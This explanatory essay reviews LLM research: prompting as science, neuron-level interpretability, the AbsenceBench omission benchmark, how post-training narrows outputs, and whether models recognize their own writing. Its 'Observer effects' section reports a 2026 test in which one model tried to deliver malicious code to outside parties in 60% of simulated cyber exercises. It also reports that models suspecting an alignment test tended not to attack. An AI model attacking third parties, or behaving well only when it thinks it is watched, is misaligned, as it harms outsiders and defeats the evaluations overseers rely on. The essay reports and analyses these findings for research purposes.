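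Another worry is that findings about one model won't apply to others. Holtzman and Tan reply that several prompting methods, including chain-of-thought and giving examples in the prompt, have worked across families of large models. These methods became famous partly because they worked so widely, so we can't infer from them how often an ordinary finding carries over. Holtzman and Tan are right, though, that trying a finding on other models helps separate basic capabilities from one model's quirks.

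### Observer effects

Holtzman and Tan also argue that LLMs are easier to study than people. Researchers can make them almost deterministic, run many experiments on the same subject in parallel, and go back and change one detail. They add that LLMs "do not suffer from observer effects." In psychology, an observer effect occurs when people behave differently because they know someone is studying them.

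Evidence from 2026 makes this last claim hard to maintain. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how often eight recent models attacked parties outside their task in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises for the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to such parties in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, which would check whether it avoided such attacks, in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers therefore could not confidently credit the improvement to better alignment.

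*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes noticing a test from acting differently because of it. Only the second is an observer effect, and the comparison between models doesn't prove that it occurred. Järviniemi and colleagues saw signs of it in transcripts from a related experiment, where models that suspected an alignment test generally didn't attack.

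Holtzman and Tan are still right that researchers can repeat an experiment on the same weights, which keep no memory of the first run. Researchers can therefore measure observer effects by running a scenario with and without signs that it is a test. But they may not recognize every sign, and a model may detect a test without its output showing it. The problem is probably small for ciphers, where there is little reason for a model to hold back, and serious for questions about how a model will behave when it detects no monitoring.

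### Holtzman's return to the residual stream

On his undated personal page, Holtzman says he has often called mechanistic interpretability "overrated." He finds it "very cool," but thinks the vast majority of students want to work on it while much of the insight comes from studying behavior. He also thinks the mechanistic interpretability community and the alignment community, which works on making AI systems act as people intend, have become "somewhat less ambitious."

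Holtzman has nevertheless decided to return to mechanistic interpretability, which he abandoned in 2021 after a brief period of excitement. He is slowly becoming convinced that Transformer LLMs are simpler than he thought, but that they don't fit the kinds of explanation people were looking for. He therefore wants to study how they pass information through the residual stream. He can do this without giving up prompting, which he defended as scientific inquiry in his Stanford talk in April 2026.

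Other researchers have recently argued that networks are simpler than they seemed. Interpretability researchers had long known of neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Sparse autoencoders were meant to separate those concepts.

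In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated jobs had grown by association. One first detected "iy," then "diy," and finally "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentage depends on what one counts as a single job.

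In November, Anthropic published related work by Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and text about the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

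They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This matters more for Holtzman's project, because messages in the residual stream would be much harder to follow if their meaning changed from layer to layer.

Even if individual neurons are readable, an explanation built from them may not be short. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, meaning that only a small share of them matters for any one token. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

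### Control through prompts

Holtzman and Tan also want prompt science to make models easier to control. They ask whether there is a minimal set of "control primitives," pieces of prompt that people could combine to change a model's behavior in any way they liked. They compare this to how universal computation emerges from simple logical operations. For example, engineers can build any logic circuit from copies of a single operation, which outputs "false" only when both inputs are "true."

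The comparison sets a high standard, because a logical operation does the same thing wherever an engineer puts it. The effect of a sentence in a prompt can change when someone adds another sentence. For example, "Answer briefly" and "explain every step" may each work well alone but interfere with each other when combined. A set of primitives would need rules for predicting how such combinations behave.

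Holtzman and Tan leave open whether these primitives exist and don't propose any candidates. Hewitt and colleagues' new words for Gemma come close in some ways, but the researchers had to train them into the model, and seven words for seven traits are far from a set that can produce any behavior.

Neurons may offer another way to control a model. Each one adds a multiple of a fixed list of numbers to the residual stream, and researchers can add that list themselves to push the model toward a behavior. Shone and Dunlap found that this steers models about as well as methods that require training. Unlike prompting, though, it requires access to the model's internals.

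Holtzman and Tan also ask which prompts will keep working when a company updates its model, and how to keep control of the model when someone else's text is designed to subvert that control. If a set of primitives failed after each update, researchers would have to find a new set each time.

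## What has the lab found about how models behave?

The lab has also run its own experiments, mostly by prompting models. In the most developed one, *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The models, which included some of the best available in early 2025, often failed at this task, though a simple computer program could do it.

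### Finding the missing lines

The benchmark has 4,302 cases in three domains: poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to software). The prompts present the task as an everyday one. In the poetry prompt, a student has recited a poem from memory and wants to know which lines they skipped. The two texts together average about 5,000 tokens, which is short by current standards.

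Fu and colleagues score the answers with F1, which combines two fractions. Suppose 10 lines are missing and a model lists 8, of which 6 are correct. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.6. F1 is their harmonic mean:

2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / (0.75 + 0.6) = 0.67

The benchmark would report this as 67. A model that repeated the whole original would get an F1 of only about 18, because its recall would be perfect but its precision would be 0.1.

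Of the 14 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score across the domains, 71.2, when it reasoned at length before answering. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 69.6. Claude scored 96.0 on numbers but only 40.0 on GitHub, the highest GitHub score of any model. Mixtral-8x7B, a small open model, scored 4.9 on the poems and would have scored higher by repeating them in full.

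Extra reasoning helped a little. Fu and colleagues report a gain of 7.9% relative to the score without reasoning. Gemini gained 7.6 points and Claude 2.7. The reasoning added about 8,000 tokens on average, more than the length of the input, and the researchers suspect that the models were copying out the original as they looked for gaps.

They also tested whether three models could find lines that had been added to the copy instead of removed from it. In another test, they put the marker "<missing line>" wherever they had removed something.

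| Model | Poems: removed | Poems: removed and marked | Poems: added | GitHub: removed | GitHub: removed and marked | GitHub: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 87.4 | 99.5 | 35.7 | 64.9 | 97.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 | 50.4 | 99.5 | 31.3 | 46.8 | 92.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 60.7 | 99.5 | 29.0 | 46.8 | 86.2 |

On average, the models scored 56.9 points lower on removed lines than on added ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the added lines were about Harry Potter characters and the prompt said so. A model can spot Harry Potter in a Victorian poem without looking at the original, but it has to compare the two texts to find a removed line. Adding lines from another poem by the same author would have made a better test.

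Fu and colleagues also varied the share of missing lines from none to half and found that, surprisingly, models did worse when fewer lines were missing. The researchers suggest that scattered gaps interrupt a model more often as it lists the missing lines. The scoring may also explain part of this, because a model that simply repeats the whole original earns an F1 of 67 when half the lines are missing but only 18 when a tenth are.

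### Is attention to blame?

Fu and colleagues think the problem may come from how Transformers work. To process a token, the network computes a "query", compares it with a "key" for each earlier token, and draws most on the tokens whose keys match. A line removed from the copy has no keys there, so the network has nothing to attend to.

The removed line still has keys in the original, which is part of the same prompt, so a network could in principle check each line of the original for a match in the copy. The hypothesis therefore has to be that this search is hard, rather than impossible, for a Transformer to learn or carry out. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why Claude scored 96 on numbers and 40 on GitHub, since a removed number leaves no key in the copy either. The numbers may have been easier because many of the sequences rise or fall by a fixed step, so a model can notice a gap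 from the neighboring numbers.

The markers were meant to test the hypothesis by giving the network something to attend to. They raised scores by an average of 35.7% in relative terms, or about 16 points, counting a second version that used a row of underlines. But a marker also reveals how many lines are missing and where. The model no longer has to compare the texts, because it can find the line before the marker in the original and copy out the next one. This would make the task easier under almost any theory of why it was hard, and it would help a person too. A stricter test would also put some markers where nothing was missing, so that the network had something to attend to at each gap without the markers revealing which gaps were real.

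A rival explanation is that models are bad at producing complete lists. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models short lists of words and simple rules, such as "contains a double letter." Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, F1 scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.77 when the models judged words one at a time, but only from 0.26 to 0.48 when they had to list all the words that fit. AbsenceBench asks for a list, so this weakness probably lowers models' scores on it. It can't be the whole explanation, because the test with added lines also asked for a list. The researchers also planted errors in answer keys and asked models to review them. With false alarms subtracted, the models caught 30% of wrongly added items and 9% of omitted ones.

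### Newer models and harder omissions

These AbsenceBench scores are dated. The benchmark's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still covers the 14 original models, so its results don't show how well the models of late 2026 do. One reason to expect newer models to do better is that Chen and colleagues found that letting GPT-5.1 reason first shrank its gap between judging and listing from 0.259 to 0.008 on their simple rules.

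An agent that can run programs could also avoid the problem by running a standard file comparison. When Chen and colleagues asked models to write each rule as code instead of applying it, F1 rose to about 0.99. For AbsenceBench, the aggregator Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)* lists a May 2026 result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, in a pipeline that apparently has it write code. It scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers but only 44.7 on GitHub pull requests. The GitHub score is odd because an exact comparison should work as well on software as on poems. The code may have parsed the pull requests incorrectly, or the benchmark may score those cases in a way that lowers every system's result.

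File comparison doesn't help when the missing fact could have been worded in many ways. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this problem in medicine, where AI "scribes" listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, and a second model often checks the draft. They took accurate notes and removed, added or altered one fact in each. Eight versions of a checking model then scored each flawed note and its accurate original. The checkers ranked the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed, where 50% is chance.

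This is stronger evidence for absence blindness than the Harry Potter comparison, because both kinds of error came from the same kind of note and neither was off topic. The eight checkers weren't allowed to reason before answering, so the result may not hold for models that are. Fox works for a company that evaluates AI systems.

The concept also suggests a remedy, which is to ask whether specific facts are present instead of whether anything is missing. Fox and colleagues found that rewording the question "is anything missing?" didn't help much. They got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One prompt of this kind flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the accurate ones. The best of the original scoring checkers flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions, at a similar rate of false alarms. The new prompt also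 allowed the model to reason, so the list may not account for all of the improvement, and it still missed most of the notes with omissions.

Fu and colleagues see absence blindness as a difference between models and people, but they didn't test any people. People miss many omissions too, though perhaps no more often than they miss other errors. Fox and colleagues cite one study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of each.

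### Predicting and acting

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the month Holtzman started at Chicago, examines what models lose in post-training. It compares base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with assistants that developers had made from them using human preferences. The comparison uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting each token is, on average, as hard as guessing among eight equally likely options.

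The assistants were worse than their base models at predicting web pages, scientific papers and news. They were even worse than the base models at predicting conversations between people and assistants, the kind of text they were supposed to be good at. Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on each collection of text, but the assistants still predicted it less well.

They explain this as a trade-off. A base model has to spread probability over many continuations, because a document on the internet could go on in many ways. An assistant writing a long answer has to reach a sensible ending, which is easier if it can rely on what it will write later, so it concentrates probability on text it can predict. When the assistants were run on their own output, their most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models.

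Li and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common run of ten words or word pieces appeared in 60% of an assistant's answers. Answers to a question about Python and JavaScript shared several long passages word for word and in the same order, with more varied text between them. The researchers call these "anchor spans." They found no such structure in the base model's answers, even after adjusting the sampling so that the two models used a similar variety of phrases overall.

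If assistants rely on anchor spans, an assistant asked the same question many times will return to the same few passages, which anyone can check. Li and colleagues go further and describe these passages as an implicit blueprint that the model uses to plan ahead. As evidence, they report that a simple predictor trained to guess upcoming tokens from a model's internal activity did better on assistants. But predictable text is easier to guess whether or not it was planned, so a model that had merely learned some stock passages would give the same result.

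They also suggest that the trade-off may be fundamental for any model of fixed size. They only sketch the argument, and their experiments cover one broad approach to post-training on models that are now old. Even if they are right, the limit applies to a single model, and they point out that a system could use a base model to predict and an assistant to act. For now, a base model is the better choice for estimating how likely a piece of ordinary text is.

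### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure how narrow a model's options are. Their "branching factor" is the effective number of choices a model has at each token:

BF = exp(H / N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the output and H is the total uncertainty about that output, measured with natural logarithms instead of in bits. Suppose a reply has three tokens, with four equally likely options for the first, two equally likely options for the second after each of those, and one for the third. That makes 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 equally likely replies. The branching factor is the cube root of 8, or 2, as if the model had two options at every step. Unlikely options count for less, so a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99% and 1% counts as about 1.06 options.

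A real model has too many possible replies to list, so Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 sampled outputs per prompt. They used nucleus sampling, which discards the least likely tokens, so the figures describe what a model writes under those settings. Post-training usually reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five. The drop could be much larger at the start of an answer, for example from 12 to 1.2.

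The branching factor also tends to fall as a model writes. This happens in base models too, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. To find out why, the researchers replaced the beginning of an output with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. So models seem to narrow their own options by building on what they have already written, and surprising text can widen those options again.

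If an assistant has few real options, the sampling settings shouldn't matter much. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics exam questions, comparing the usual settings with much looser ones. The branching factors in the table are lower than those above because they measured them at the usual settings, which favor likely tokens more strongly.

| Model | Branching factor | Accuracy, usual to loosest settings | Relative drop |
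|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (assistant) | 1.28 | 78.5% to 75.9% | 3% |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 1.31 | 78.0% to 63.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 1.23 | 66.3% to 59.7% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (assistant) | 1.31 | 63.0% to 50.5% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1.35 | 54.0% to 37.0% | 31% |

Yang and colleagues summarize this as a drop of under 10% for assistants, but the smaller Llama assistant lost 20%. Branching factor matches the size of the drop better than the division into assistants and base models does, though five models are too few to settle much. The small assistant and the large base model have the same branching factor and lost about the same share of their accuracy. The DeepSeek model is an exception, since it has the lowest branching factor but not the smallest drop.

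The researchers also call the branching factor a strong predictor of how much accuracy varies between samples. This holds among models of the same size, but not always across sizes. Two DeepSeek models of different sizes both had a branching factor of 1.23, yet the smaller one's accuracy on single answers varied nearly twice as much. The branching factor counts how many ways a model might continue, but does not measure whether those continuations lead to different answers.

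Yang and colleagues think post-training mostly steers a model onto narrow paths that the base model already contained. To test this, they let a large base model write and had a small assistant supply a word whenever the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor fell. This shows that a few words can narrow a base model's options, which is useful for controlling it by prompting. It doesn't show that post-training works only this way. Li and colleagues couldn't restore the assistants' predictions by further training, which suggests that post-training may change more than the opening words.

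The stage of post-training that lowers the branching factor most varies between models. In the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, training on example answers lowered it by 42.3% and training on preferences lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion version, training on example answers lowered it by 14.9% and training on preferences by 25.6%.

In one experiment, the lab kept the first part of a DeepSeek model's answer, sampled a new continuation, and reported that accuracy fell sharply. It concluded that the model had committed to a path and that leaving that path late in the answer hurts accuracy. This is puzzling, because the original answer was also a random continuation of the same opening. A new continuation drawn with the same settings should be correct just as often on average, so something else must have differed between the two conditions. Sampling alternatives early still makes sense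 if one wants variety, because more options are open then.

*Beyond Surface Alignment*, a 2026 dissertation, continues the work and includes a chapter on the branching factor. A low branching factor is encouraging for the lab's wider aims. If chance has little effect on an assistant's reply, the reply depends more on the prompt, and a metamodel given the prompt could predict more of the reply.

### Recognizing one's own writing

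Bai, a doctoral researcher, and others in the group asked whether models can recognize their own writing. For *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), they had ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each write 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all the texts. In one task it said whether it had written each text, and in the other it picked the author from a list of the ten models.

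Each model wrote a tenth of the texts, so a model that always denied authorship would be right 90% of the time on the first task. The models averaged 82.1% on the shorter texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. Some, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, almost never claimed to have written a text, while GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of them. On the second task, the models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

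On the longer texts, 97.7% of the models' guesses went to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, the models often described these families as top-tier and associated them with good writing. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because of the phrase "not merely," but the text was by Gemini, which used that phrase more than any other model in the sample. Bai and colleagues call this a hierarchical bias, which predicts that a model asked who wrote a polished text will name a famous model regardless of who wrote it.

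The second task also depends on whether a model knows its own name. Nine of the ten could name their family when asked, and GLM said it was Claude half the time. But GPT-5 once dismissed "gpt-5" as a fake option because it thought no such model had come out. The yes-or-no task avoids this problem, but developers may have trained their models not to claim authorship. GPT-5 wrote that claiming a text without certainty "isn't a good idea." A model like that could fail the test out of caution, even if it had some ability to tell its own texts from others. Showing it two texts and asking which one it wrote would help separate caution from inability, because it could no longer just say no.

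Other researchers have found that models used as judges tend to prefer their own writing. Bai and colleagues argue that self-recognition probably isn't the main reason, since the models don't have it, and that familiar style is a better explanation. Their experiment shows only that models can't reliably report which texts are theirs. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model's own texts still affect it differently. The assistants in that study predicted their own output with unusual confidence, so the probabilities contained a clue to authorship, even if a model asked directly might not be able to use it.
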